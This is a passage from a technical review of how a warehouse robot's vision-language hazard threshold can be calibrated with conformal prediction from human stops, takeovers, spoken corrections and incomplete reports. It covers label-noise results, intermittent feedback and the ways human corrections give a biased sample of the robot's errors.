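Wang and colleagues also have a version for feedback errors that come in streaks, as when a sensor sticks. It probes the feedback at the start of each interval and assumes whatever it finds will last until the next probe. They tested this on predicting the aesthetic ratings of photographs, with half the signals wrong on average. Coverage stayed near the target when errors typically lasted a long time and probes were frequent.

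A probe with full constraints can't detect a broken report button, because the robot gets every hazard right and nobody would press the button even if it worked. The paper's schedule runs all the full-constraint probes first, so the method would find nothing to correct in the first 95% of the intervals.

The natural repair is to estimate d and f separately and replace r with

(r − f) / (d − f)

which equals the true error on average even if the two rates differ. At d = 0.2 and f = 0, each report counts as five misses and raises q by 0.0495. Ninety-nine silent judgments lower q by the same amount, so the threshold balances at one report a day, which corresponds to five misses.

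Training rounds with full constraints measure f, and those without constraints measure d. But at α = 5%, only two or three rounds out of 50 would have no constraints, and in those the robot would deliberately ignore every hazard. An operator could run them with props after hours, but the resulting d would probably be too high for ordinary work, because people are more likely to notice a robot driving through a row of cones than one that fails to recognize a faint puddle. An engineer who assumes d = 0.4 when it is actually 0.2 ends up with a 10% miss rate. Checking randomly chosen judgments from normal operation is a better way to estimate d.

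### What research on noisy labels implies

Related work studies wrong labels in the data used to set the threshold. The best-known result comes from *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which calibrated an image classifier on labels from a single annotator. That annotator disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. Reassuringly, coverage of the majority label rose from 90% to about 93%. Random errors add labels to which the model assigns low probability. These labels get high scores, which raises the threshold.

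In synthetic experiments with ten classes and a 90% coverage target, Einbinder and colleagues found that changing 5% of labels at random raised coverage to around 94%. When they instead relabelled cases from the rarest class as the most common one, coverage fell below the target. They note that this error is not unusual in medicine, where annotators may record a rare abnormality as normal. A robot's log has the same pattern if it records unreported hazards as harmless scenes. They also prove that, for any label noise, some score function gives lower coverage with the noisy labels than with clean ones. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to other losses, including the proportion of false negatives, which is closer to a robot's miss rate than coverage is.

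Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, found a similar split when picking candidates, such as drug compounds, whose true value exceeds a cutoff. Noise that averaged zero reduced the method's ability to find good candidates by more than 20%, while noise that shifted the calibration values upward made it accept more bad candidates than its target allowed.

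*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023) gives the most useful formula for hazards, because it deals with each class separately. The formula is the share of real hazards that score below a given threshold, minus the share of cases labelled as hazards that score below it. Averaged over calibration sets, this difference is how far coverage of real hazards departs from its target, up to a small sampling term. If 95% of the labelled hazards score below 0.80 but only 85% of the real ones do, a threshold of 0.80 gives 85% coverage where the operator expects 95%.

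The formula also shows when missing labels are harmless. If people label a random fifth of all real hazards and nothing else, the scores of the labelled hazards have the same distribution as those of all real hazards. Class-by-class calibration on them therefore gives the right threshold, only with less data. The same 20% reporting rate quintuples the miss rate in the online update because that update counts unlabelled hazards as hits, whereas class-by-class calibration leaves them out.

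Sesia and colleagues start their correction methods by assuming that label errors are random, in the sense that once the true class is known, the recorded label doesn't depend on what the case looks like. But hazards that people overlook are likely to be small, faint or half hidden, and the VLM probably finds those hard too. If so, the labelled sample lacks the high scores that calibration needs most.

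Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, return to the online setting with uniform noise, where a share ε of the labels is replaced by random draws from K classes. They find a lasting gap between the target and the actual miss rate:

α − e = ε/(1 − ε) × (1 − α − average set size / K)

The balance equation gives the same expression. A random label usually falls outside a small prediction set, so it counts as a false miss and pushes the threshold up. If the sets contain most of the classes, random labels push the threshold down instead, and coverage falls short.

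Their remedy subtracts the average effect of random labels, which requires knowing ε. On ImageNet with 15% noise and a 90% coverage target, it reduced the coverage gap from 8.4 percentage points to 0.2 and the average set size from 171 labels to 13. This improvement shows how much an accurate model of the errors can help. But a robot would need a model of who reports what, and uniform random labels describe that poorly.

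### Results that arrive with a known probability

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* instead relies on knowing p, the probability that a result arrives. Its method, intermittent quantile tracking, uses the update

q(t+1) = q(t) + (γ/p(t)) (err(t) − α) obs(t)

Here obs(t) is 1 if the result is available and 0 if it isn't. On average over obs(t), p(t) cancels and the threshold moves by γ(err(t) − α), as it would with full feedback.

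Dividing by p matters when inspectors check some places more often than others. Suppose half of the warehouse's hazards are in a busy aisle, where the robot misses 2% of them and inspectors check half of its judgments. The other half are in a storeroom, where it misses 8% and inspectors check one judgment in 20. The true miss rate is 5%, but the rate among checked judgments is only about 2.5%, because most of them come from the aisle. Using that lower rate would make q fall. Dividing by p makes each storeroom result count ten times as much as one from the aisle, so the average is 5%.

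For a constant step size, the guarantee is

|average error − α| ≤ (B + max γ/p) / (γT).

If inspectors check 10% of all judgments, the warehouse bound after 30 days is 3.7 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for full feedback. That is a surprisingly small increase for 90% less checking, but individual steps become much larger. A checked miss now raises q by 0.095, enough to make the robot suddenly much more hesitant.

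*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* states the bound as if it held in every run, but the proof takes an expectation over which results arrive. The bound is therefore safer to read as applying to the average over many possible patterns of checks, and one robot with an unlucky pattern could do worse.

The paper tested the method on Amazon stock prices, with the true price revealed 10% of the time and a coverage target of 90%. The table shows averages over five runs with a simple autoregressive forecast. The step setting is a multiplier on the largest recent score.

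| Step setting | Coverage without dividing by p | Coverage with dividing by p | Average interval width, without | Average interval width, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 87.6% | 9 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 87.6% | 90.3% | 17 | 47 |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 93.7% | 47 | 425 |

Each result with division matches the result without division one row down. When p is the same in every round, dividing by 0.1 only makes the step ten times larger. The experiment therefore shows that the step size has to suit the amount of feedback, but it doesn't test the correction for uneven attention.

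Average coverage also doesn't show long runs of errors. With a transformer forecaster and the smallest step, dividing by p raised coverage from 36% to 81%, but the longest run of consecutive misses still averaged 89.

The paper then uses the method in ConformalDAgger, a robot that asks a person for help when its uncertainty is high. The guarantee requires p to be the same for hits and misses in the same situation, and voluntary reports violate this condition.

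The effect on the threshold is easy to work out. Let p₁ be the probability that the software learns of a miss and p₀ the probability that it learns of a hit. If the software divides by any single constant p, upward and downward steps balance when

e / (1 − e) = (p₀ / p₁) × α / (1 − α).

The constant p has dropped out, so changing it cannot fix the problem. If staff report 20% of misses and confirm 2% of hits, the miss rate settles at about 0.5%, and the robot imposes far more constraints than the operator wanted. If hits are easier to confirm than misses are to report, perhaps because a remote operator looks at the camera whenever the robot stops, the miss rate settles too high. With p₀ = 50% and p₁ = 20%, the robot misses 11.6% of hazards. As p₀ approaches zero, so does the miss rate. This is the earlier case, in which the update skips silence and can only raise q.

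Dividing misses by p₁ and hits by p₀ would restore the target if both divisors are known and nonzero. It is simpler to make p₁ and p₀ equal by choosing at random which judgments to check. Skalse and colleagues use random queries in this way. Each query reveals the true answer, so it provides unbiased evidence about every candidate threshold, including those the system never deployed.

### Starting from a prior over scores

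The 2025 mirror-descent method of Wang and colleagues uses a prior as a good starting guess, which helps when only a few results arrive. For a robot, the prior could be the distribution of hazard scores from the factory or from a similar warehouse.

Mirror descent is a form of gradient descent that takes its steps on a transformed scale. Here the transformation is essentially the prior's cumulative distribution, the share of scores that the prior expects below each value, plus a small term that keeps it strictly increasing. Ignoring that term, a checked miss with γ = 0.01 and p = 0.1 moves the threshold up by 9.5 percentiles of the prior, for example from the 85th to the 94.5th. This step changes q only a little where the prior expects many scores, and more where it expects few, since there is little reason to stop there.

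Wang and colleagues state their long-run guarantee as an expectation over observations. A Bayesian alternative that also uses a prior has no such guarantee and must store all past feedback, while the mirror-descent version stores only the current threshold.

The method was tested on locating devices in three buildings from the signal strengths of 520 wireless access points. The true position was available with probability 0.5 in the first building, 0.3 in the second and 0.1 in the third. Over 2,400 cases, the method's miss rate converged to the 10% target, while the Bayesian alternative's miss rate ended above it. The mirror-descent version also had a lower cumulative loss than the intermittent method without a prior.

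The simulation set these probabilities, so the algorithm had the correct values, and they didn't depend on whether a prediction was right. A robot that learns from voluntary reports has neither advantage. The prior changes how quickly the threshold moves through different scores, but not the balance between upward and downward steps. If the software counts silence as success and staff report one miss in five, the robot still ends up missing a quarter of the hazards, however good its prior.

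## Turning stops, takeovers and spoken corrections into calibration data

People who work near a robot already correct it by pressing the stop button, taking the controls or calling out "mind the spill". Each correction gives a calibration method feedback about a particular moment, but some forms are more informative than others. A stop shows only that something looked wrong. A takeover also shows what the person preferred to do. A spoken correction can name the hazard, which is closest to the information used in the threshold update.

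### A stop

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, built a warning system entirely from stops. A person watches the robot work, in simulation or for real, and ends the run as soon as it looks unsafe, without having to give a reason. The software stores the robot's last state, which can be its position and velocity or a compressed camera image. After N stops, the method draws a region around the N flagged states that should contain at least a share 1 − ε of the states the person would flag in future. ε corresponds to the target miss rate α.

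The nonconformity score of a new state is its distance to the nearest flagged state. To find the cutoff R, the software measures the distance from each of the N flagged states to its nearest neighbour among the others, then sorts these distances from smallest to largest. R is the distance in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The robot raises an alert whenever it comes within R of any flagged state, so the alert region is a set of balls of equal size.

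Suppose a worker has stopped a robot five times in a 12-metre corridor, at 2.0, 2.3, 2.8, 3.4 and 9.0 metres from the door. The distances to the nearest other stop are 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 5.6 metres. If the operator accepts ε = 1/3, the position is 6 × 2/3 = 4, so R is the fourth-smallest distance, 0.6 metres. The robot then raises an alert between 1.4 and 4.0 metres and between 8.4 and 9.6 metres. With ε = 20%, the position is 4.8, rounded up to 5, and R rises to 5.6 metres. The alert region then covers the whole corridor because of the one isolated stop at 9.0 metres. The smallest ε the method allows is 1/(N + 1), which is about 17% with five stops. Reaching 5% would take 19 stops.

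The method uses full conformal prediction, which allows the same stops to be used both to build the region and to calibrate it. Split conformal prediction would set some stops aside for calibration, a substantial loss when there are only 25 in total. Full conformal prediction instead treats each stored state in turn as if it were the new one and compares it with the rest. Normally the software would have to repeat these comparisons for every new state, because the new state takes part in them.

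Feldman and colleagues prove that, with nearest-neighbour distances, R can be computed without the new state. Adding a state to the collection can only bring a stored state's nearest neighbour closer, so leaving the new state out can make R too large but not too small, and coverage can't fall below 1 − ε. If no two pairs of states are exactly the same distance apart, coverage also can't exceed 1 − ε by more than 2/(N + 1).

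The robot checks at every step of a run whether its state is in the region, and successive steps are far from independent. The guarantee still holds because each stopped run contributes only its last state to the calibration data. If the person would stop a run, then with probability at least 1 − ε the state where they would stop it lies in the region, and the robot gives its alert at or before that state.

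The proof does not guarantee that the warning comes earlier, so a robot that needs a metre to brake could already be on the wet tiles when it gets the warning. The remedy is to stop the training runs early, or to store the state from a few steps before each stop.

The guarantee holds for any measure of distance, even a useless one, though a useless one would produce a huge region and constant alerts. To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues also use the runs that the person let finish. They subtract the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest flagged one, so a state that resembles both gets a less alarming score.

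### How well the warnings worked

The main test on camera images used a simulated drone that steers by what it sees and must fly through a gate. One of the authors watched 200 flights and stopped the 45 that looked likely to miss the gate. In each of 20 random splits, the method learned from 30 stopped and 100 completed flights and was tested on the remaining 15 stopped and 55 completed ones. The average miss rate stayed below ε for every way of compressing the images.

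The paper shows false alarms only as curves, without quoting a rate. Simple compression methods fitted to the task gave fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large pretrained image model. All 20 splits reuse the same 45 stops by the same person, so the averages are weak evidence of how the method would do with another labeller.

In a second simulation, the robot acted on the warnings. A drone with no information about four obstacles collided in 52% of its flights. Feldman and colleagues used 25 collisions as flagged states, set ε = 0.1, and had the drone switch to a backup controller whenever its plan entered the region. The backup controller steers towards an earlier flight that went well. With this change, the drone collided in 14% of 50 flights.

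Treating the region as one more obstacle for the ordinary planner worked much less well, and the drone collided in 32% of flights. It avoided the places where it used to crash but now crashed near the obstacles' corners, which the region didn't cover.

To prepare for the real flights, one author reviewed 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 of them, for example when the drone flew under a table or through a ladder. Setting ε to 0.096 should reduce the share of unsafe flights to about 0.52 × 0.096 = 5%, if nearly all remaining failures come from missed alerts. The real drone then flew 30 times with the modified controller, five times for each of six combinations of start and goal. It stayed higher above the table and out of the ladder. The paper gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for these flights, so they show that the method can run on a real drone but don't test the 5% estimate.

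### What the guarantee covers

The method guarantees that, on average over the sets of stops it might have learned from, the system raises an alert in at least a share 1 − ε of the runs that the labeller would stop. This holds only if the robot keeps the same policy and works in the same conditions. If the labeller doesn't recognise a chemical spill as dangerous, the region won't cover chemical spills, and the miss rate won't include them.

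Changed conditions can be expensive. Let δ be the total variation distance between the old and new flagged states, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. Coverage can then drop by up to

N/(N + 1) × (2δ − δ²).

With 25 stops and δ = 0.1, that is 18 percentage points. In a test with ε = 5%, Feldman and colleagues collected flights that all started in one half of a room. The miss rate rose sharply as more of the later flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the collected flights had started in that other half, the miss rate stayed close to 5% regardless of how many later flights started there. Including a few examples of each kind of failure helped much more than matching the proportions in which they later occurred.

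Labellers may also disagree. The paper suggests building a separate region from each person's stops and checking whether each region covers the other person's stops. If one doesn't, the robot can raise an alert when a situation falls in either region, which satisfies both people but produces more alerts.

A warehouse robot would need to store camera features instead of floor coordinates, since spills move around. Even then, the region would be used alongside the VLM's threshold without correcting it. A stop doesn't show whether the VLM missed a puddle or the worker just wanted the robot out of the way.

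### A takeover

A takeover also supplies an action. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* uses these actions in ConformalDAgger. The name comes from DAgger (dataset aggregation), an older method in which an expert supplies the right actions for situations the robot got into, and the robot retrains on them.

In ConformalDAgger, the robot's policy predicts an action, such as the next position of its gripper, and the software puts an interval around each coordinate. When the person supplies an action, the software checks whether it falls inside the intervals. If the robot predicts 30 cm for one coordinate with a margin of 2 cm and the person moves to 36 cm, that counts as an error, so the interval grows. If the person moves to 31 cm, the interval shrinks a little. These changes follow the intermittent update rule. Once the interval exceeds a set size, the robot asks for help.

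With earlier versions of DAgger, the robot also asks for help, but it estimates its uncertainty from the training data and keeps the person's answers for later retraining. With ConformalDAgger, an answer changes how soon the robot asks again during the same run.

In the simulated test, an arm carried a cup to the spot an expert preferred, and at episode 5 of 15 the expert's preference changed to a different spot. Until then, the expert had stepped in about 20% of the time. In that episode, the rate rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger. It stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which calls for the expert when several copies of the policy disagree and a safety classifier also flags a problem, presumably because all the copies had learned the old spot.

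ConformalDAgger's intervals missed the expert's action at most 40% of the time, and later about 20%. EnsembleDAgger's figures were 100% and 40%. After the expert's preference changed, SafeDAgger, which uses only a classifier, also queried the expert less often than ConformalDAgger did. LazyDAgger, which keeps the expert in control for longer, queried more often. When the preference didn't change, all four methods did about equally well.

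In the hardware test, an arm with seven joints wiped a line off a whiteboard. A person first demonstrated a straight wipe 50 times by remote control, then switched to a zigzag. The robot performed the task 25 times before retraining. ConformalDAgger requested about 35 time steps of help in total from the person who zigzagged, and fewer from one who kept wiping straight. EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger increased their requests only slightly. LazyDAgger requested no help in some episodes, but in the others it requested about as much as ConformalDAgger. In the paper's visual comparison, ConformalDAgger produced a more distinct zigzag after retraining than EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger did.

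The probability of feedback was known in both tests, unlike with voluntary takeovers. The simulated expert stepped in with a fixed probability of 20%, and the whiteboard interface prompted the person at the same rate.

### Why an action doesn't identify the missed hazard

ConformalDAgger counts an error whenever the person's action falls outside the interval, whatever the reason. In these tests the reason was a change of preference, and the straight wipe was not unsafe. That definition is right for learning how someone likes to work, but too broad for calibrating hazard judgments.

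When a worker grabs the joystick and steers the delivery robot to the left side of an aisle, the robot may have missed a puddle on the right. Alternatively, the worker may have seen a forklift coming or wanted to keep the right side free for a pallet. Or the robot may have recognised the puddle but driven closer to it than the worker liked. Only a missed hazard should raise q, but the recorded path looks the same in every case.

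Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, let operators correct how strongly a safety controller reacts. Like CORE's filter, the controller uses control barrier functions, but it pushes back against the operator's hand through the joystick instead of overriding the command. After a session, the operator watches a replay and marks at a few moments how strong the push should have been. The software then adjusts two gains that determine how early and how firmly the controller responds, and leaves the list of hazards unchanged. In CORE's terms, such a correction concerns the function κ. If an engineer used it to update the threshold instead, the robot would become more likely to treat dry floors as hazards because it had driven too fast near a wet one.

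The robot's reason for asking for help can narrow down why a takeover happened, but that reason isn't always a hazard. ThriftyDAgger, another relative of DAgger, requests a takeover in unfamiliar states and in states where the robot is predicted to fail. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate concerns task success, not physical harm.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) separates two kinds of request. A VLM chooses among several possible actions and "none of the above", and conformal prediction determines which of these options remain plausible. If several remain, the robot asks the person a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks them to take over. The takeover shows the robot how to do something it couldn't do, so again it isn't evidence of a missed hazard.

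### Recovering the reason for a takeover

*OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) addresses the ambiguity by recording the moments before the takeover, the part that the person controlled, and a sentence from the person about what was wrong. The first recording shows the behaviour that prompted the takeover, and the second shows a better way to continue. Neither shows which property of the scene mattered, so the person's sentence is needed to identify it.

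A VLM turns these records into a short program with two main parts. One determines when the correction applies, for example while the arm is placing a mug. The other scores how bad the situation is, for example by how close the mug is to the coffee machine. The software then checks that the score is higher in the recording before the takeover than while the person was in control. If it isn't, the VLM revises the program.

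The alarm level also comes from the recordings. It is the lowest badness measured shortly before any takeover while the program applied, on the assumption that that much badness was enough to make a person step in. If the program had been fixed in advance, this would be the conformal threshold for a miss rate of 1/(n + 1) with n corrections, or about 11% with eight. But the VLM writes the program from the same corrections, so that miss rate isn't guaranteed. A recording that starts too early also includes harmless moments, which can lower the alarm level and cause false alarms.

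On a coffee-mug task in simulation, the method reached 84% success after eight corrections, while retraining on the person's actions reached 28% with at least as many. On a real arm, three to six corrections per task raised the average share of completed steps from 35.1% to 61.0%. In another test, Bahety and colleagues wrote a program from a single correction about hitting a steam handle. The program raised the alarm and prevented the collision in all ten new scenes they tried. They steered the arm towards the handle every time, so the test did not measure false alarms.

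### A spoken correction

If the sentence provides so much of the information, a person might as well start with it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues for this because a demonstrated path around a laptop is consistent with many rules, such as avoiding the laptop, keeping to the left or staying close to the table edge. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" names both the object and the danger. Demonstrations are better than words for showing how much something matters.

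In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) connect such sentences to a safety controller. When a person says "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", OWLv2, a model that finds objects from a description, draws boxes around the matching parts of the camera image. The robot uses its depth camera to place the boxes on the floor plan and adds them to the areas it must not enter.

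The controller then works out which states still allow the robot to avoid the new area. It uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes, for each position and heading, how well the robot can stay clear even if disturbances push it the wrong way. States from which it can't stay clear also count as unsafe, since a moving robot needs room to turn. The controller doesn't override the planner until the robot reaches the edge of this larger unsafe set, and then it steers the robot away.

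Computing the set from scratch is slow. Santos and colleagues start each computation from the previous solution, because a new forbidden area changes the solution mostly near that area. In the simulated test where they varied the timing of the instruction, the update took three seconds.

The experiments compared the system with a controller that knew only the mapped obstacles and with planners that had no safety filter. In two simulated homes, only the full system avoided both the ordinary obstacles and the areas named in words. The result was the same for a real robot in a room with caution tape, where the full system took 26 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 18 seconds for a planner that ignored the tape.

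The person's wording strongly affected the size of the forbidden area. When the person said "floormat and weights", the area came out at 0.83 times its true size. With "exercise station", it was about four times too large and took up most of the room. Timing also mattered, because an instruction given after 12 seconds came too late to keep the robot out of the area completely, and the controller could only get it out as fast as possible. A worker who notices the puddle when the robot is a metre away would also give the instruction too late.

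### What later systems added

In Santos and colleagues' design, instructions can only add to the forbidden area. Feng and colleagues' system uses a language model to fill in a form for each instruction, with the type of rule, the object, a distance to keep and speed limits, so "Move slowly near the sofa" becomes a speed limit instead of a forbidden area. The model filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight.

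Feng and colleagues compared their system with the perception method of Santos and colleagues in simulation, using the same kind of safety filter for both. The robot followed instructions to avoid an object or area in all trials with their system and in 70% with the older method. The older method also drew such large boxes that the robot ran out of time in 45% of trials, compared with 5% for the newer system.

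*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* introduced removal with FLEX, a system that can add, broaden or remove the features a robot tracks. After the remark about the laptop, FLEX adds the laptop as a feature, broadens it to all electronic devices, and removes a wooden bowl that no longer seems relevant. In simulated navigation tasks that needed all three edits, FLEX reached 99% of the best possible score, compared with 69% for a method that could only add features. Twelve participants who typed corrections for a simulated arm rated FLEX above the add-only method for task performance and for understanding what they meant.

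For hazards, broadening "puddle" to "shiny floor" would add spurious constraints, but staff would at least notice them. Dropping a feature because the latest remark seemed to make it irrelevant could remove a constraint that was still needed and cause the robot to miss a hazard. A cautious design would let people add constraints with a sentence but ask for confirmation before removing any. FLEX also doesn't use information about amounts, so "stay even further away from the laptop" wouldn't increase the distance.

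### What the robot has to record

The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) lists the method of Santos and colleagues among repairs to task execution, and the label fits. When told to "avoid the spill", the robot avoids that spill, but the VLM will give the next faint puddle the same low probability, and the robot will compare that probability with the same threshold. Santos and colleagues leave calibrating the vision model to future work.

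Suppose a worker calls out "there's oil on the floor" when the threshold is q = 0.80. To turn the remark into a calibration point, the software has to look up how the VLM rated the spill before anyone spoke. There are three possibilities.

- The log contains a candidate "wet floor" with a probability of 15%, so its score was 0.85. The robot missed the hazard because the score was above the threshold. The update counts a miss and raises q to 0.8095.
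- The score was 0.75, so the robot had imposed the constraint. The worker may have objected to the distance or the speed, or the software may have put the spill in the wrong place on the floor. The judgment was a hit, and q shouldn't rise.
- The log contains no matching candidate. This is an unlisted hazard with a score of 1, so the engineer should work on the prompt or the model and leave q alone.

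An engineer who records the score but not the threshold can't tell the first two apart. If the threshold q has risen to 0.86 by evening, a score of 0.85 from the morning looks like a hit even if it was a miss at the time.

| What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Camera images from before the correction | Nobody can check the correction later, and the operator can't rescore the case after changing the VLM |
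| All candidate hazards with their scores | An underrated hazard looks the same as an unlisted one |
| The threshold in force | The software can't tell a miss from a hit |
| Active constraints, speed and distance | A complaint about driving too close counts as a missed hazard |
| The kind of correction and the person's words | A stop for an unrelated reason counts as a missed hazard |
| The person, and whether the robot had asked | Different standards get mixed, and the probability of feedback is unknown |
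| The version of the VLM and its prompt | Scores from two different models end up in one ranking |

Existing systems store much of this for other purposes. Zhang and Tron log the robot's state, the operator's command, the active constraints and the camera view so that the operator can annotate a replay. A warehouse could use a similar replay at the end of a shift to ask a worker what hazard they had in mind. Yuan and colleagues' calibration records contain the observation, the instruction, the options the VLM considered and the options a person marked as correct. The software can compute the score directly from these records.

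A person reacts after the robot has made its judgment, so the time of a correction is later than the time of the error. A VLM may not be able to find the right moment in the video afterwards. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), which corrected robot arms with single sentences, people could judge when an error happened and how large it was, but a VLM that watched the same video recovered none of the failures. The software should therefore keep the log from the few seconds before each correction and link the remark to a place on the floor, not just to the latest frame.

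One hazard should also produce one calibration point, even if the robot looked at it several times. Yuan and colleagues score a whole sequence by its worst step because their robot needs every step to be right. A robot approaching a spill needs to recognize it only once, provided that it keeps the constraint afterwards and still has room to stop. If the VLM gave the spill probabilities of 10%, 15% and 12% in three frames, the score is one minus the highest probability, or 0.85. If two workers stop the robot at the same puddle, the two stops count as one miss.

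Even a perfect record of corrections contains only some of the scores that calibration needs. People correct misses, and a missed hazard has a score above the threshold q by definition. If an operator ran split conformal prediction on 99 such scores, the new threshold would be higher than the old one, however well the robot was doing. The calibration set also has to include hazards that the robot handled correctly, in the proportion in which they occur. When the robot stops for a suspected spill, it could ask a nearby worker whether the spill is real. If the worker says yes, the operator can store that answer with the score and the threshold as one confirmed hit.

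## Why human corrections are a biased sample of the robot's errors

Suppose the warehouse also collects confirmed hits, so its calibration data contain scores from both sides of the threshold. The data are still unrepresentative, because staff don't correct a random share of the misses. The chance of a correction depends on the hazard and on who is watching. Most of the resulting biases make the threshold q too low, so the robot misses more hazards than the operator intended, but some make it too high.

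### Hazards that nobody notices

Workers can only report a hazard if they notice it and recognise it as one. Few people will spot clear oil on grey concrete, and a new employee may mistake a chemical spill for water.

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers in a simulator for *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. In half of the drives, the car steered itself and kept its speed but couldn't respond to hazards, so the driver had to watch the road and take over. Each drive contained three events that became dangerous, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, and three that didn't, such as a pedestrian who stopped just short of the road. Drivers noticed hazards later at night than by day and were less likely to react to them. Most reacted before a potential hazard became a real one when they drove the car themselves, but they tended to react afterwards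 when they supervised the automation.

In the warehouse, most misses cause no visible trouble, so a supervisor who waits for trouble will report few of them. If the software counts the unreported misses as hits, q ends up too low. Excluding them also makes q too low if people and the VLM overlook the same faint puddles.

An operator can log the lighting and the type of hazard with each report, estimate a separate reporting rate for each combination, and train staff to recognise the hazards they tend to overlook. Reports still provide no estimate for a hazard that nobody on site would recognise.

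### Attention to a reliable robot

People also watch a robot less closely when it seldom needs them. According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), aviation researchers use the word "complacency" to mean that people miss automation failures at a higher rate when the automation is more reliable. The survey adds that the concept is controversial and has no agreed definition. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) concludes that in road testing, it becomes harder for a supervisor to ensure safety as the autonomy matures.

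The experimental evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues report that simulator studies have generally found no major difference in hazard perception between manual driving and partial automation. But they also describe an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers pressed a button whenever they detected a hazard, much as a warehouse worker would press a "report a problem" button. Over 40 minutes, performance declined more under automation than in manual driving. Drivers became more likely to raise false alarms and worse at telling hazardous events from harmless ones. The same pattern in the warehouse would lower the reporting rate d during a shift and raise the false-report rate f. These changes push q in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

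Laboratory studies may understate the problem because failures are so frequent in them. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people supervised a simulated car that steered towards a motorcycle in every automated trial without giving any warning. A trial took about 103 seconds, and the participants knew that the system might make such errors. People supervising a warehouse robot that misses five hazards a day, mostly without consequences, have much more opportunity to become complacent than people who have to rescue a car every couple of minutes.

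In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the backup driver was watching TV on her phone, as *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* recounts. US investigators found that automation complacency was a major factor, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), and recommended that manufacturers monitor whether drivers are paying attention.

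A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people use a simulated car that twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers' monitoring of the road rose as soon as the failure began and dropped as soon as it ended, although the researchers had expected the increase to last for some time afterwards. Trust in the car eventually recovered completely.

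Car manufacturers have responded with steering-wheel sensors and are testing cameras that face the driver. A warehouse could log whether anyone had the robot in view and record "no information" when nobody did. This would remove some of the false hits, but a camera can only show that a worker was facing the robot, not that the worker saw the puddle.

### When silence counts as approval

Some methods learn from the absence of a correction. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) assumes that an expert has a region of acceptable behaviour in mind. The expert leaves the robot alone while it stays inside this region, even if they would have acted differently, and takes over as soon as it leaves.

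The method labels the steps shortly before a takeover as bad and all earlier steps as good enough, and it treats the expert's actions during the takeover as examples to copy. It then learns a cost for every combination of situation and action. The cost should be at most zero for good-enough steps and above zero for bad ones, and during a takeover it should be lower for the expert's action than for any alternative. The penalty for violating a condition grows with the size of the violation, so a cost of 0.3 for a good-enough step adds a penalty of 0.3. After each round, the software retrains on all the data so far. Spencer and colleagues prove that a stop signal, even with no demonstration of what to do instead, is enough to learn a policy that stays within the region labelled good nearly as well as possible.

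In a test on a one-tenth-scale car learning a right turn, Expert Intervention Learning needed 311 samples of expert control before the car avoided collisions consistently, compared with 223 for HG-DAgger, which learns only from the takeovers. But the car trained with HG-DAgger weaved from side to side. Its steering jerkiness was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. Expert Intervention Learning produced smoother driving because it also learned from the stretches when the human did not take over.

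The inference from silence holds if the expert is watching, recognises every departure from acceptable behaviour and acts at once (d = 1 and f = 0). An expert watching a small car head for a wall comes close to this. For hazards that are harder to see, how much can be inferred from silence depends on d. Suppose the robot misses 5% of hazards and staff make no false reports. If staff report 90% of the misses, the chance of a miss falls from 5% to 0.5% when they report nothing. If they report 20%, it falls only to 4%. Expert Intervention Learning would label the crossings that nobody reported as good enough in both cases, and a robot that learned from them would become more willing to drive over wet tiles.

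### Late reactions

Even an attentive person needs time to react. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) measured an average delay of about two seconds for the operator of a robot arm, or roughly 15 robot actions. Their system, Sirius, therefore puts the 15 actions before each takeover in a separate class and gives them zero weight in training. When they treated these actions like any other robot behaviour, the trained policy did worse. Expert Intervention Learning also marks the last 15 steps before an intervention as bad, but mainly because its car plans 15 steps ahead and may commit to a bad path well before the expert sees it go wrong.

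A delayed correction can make a miss look like a hit. Suppose the warehouse robot moves at one metre per second and needs 1.5 metres to stop. When it is three metres from a spill, the VLM gives the spill a probability of 10%. The score is 0.90, which is above q = 0.80, so the robot drives on. A worker presses the stop button two seconds later, when the robot is one metre away and the VLM's probability has risen to 40%. Software that scores the latest image records 0.60, a hit, although the robot recognised the spill too late to stop before reaching it. Errors of this kind make q too low.

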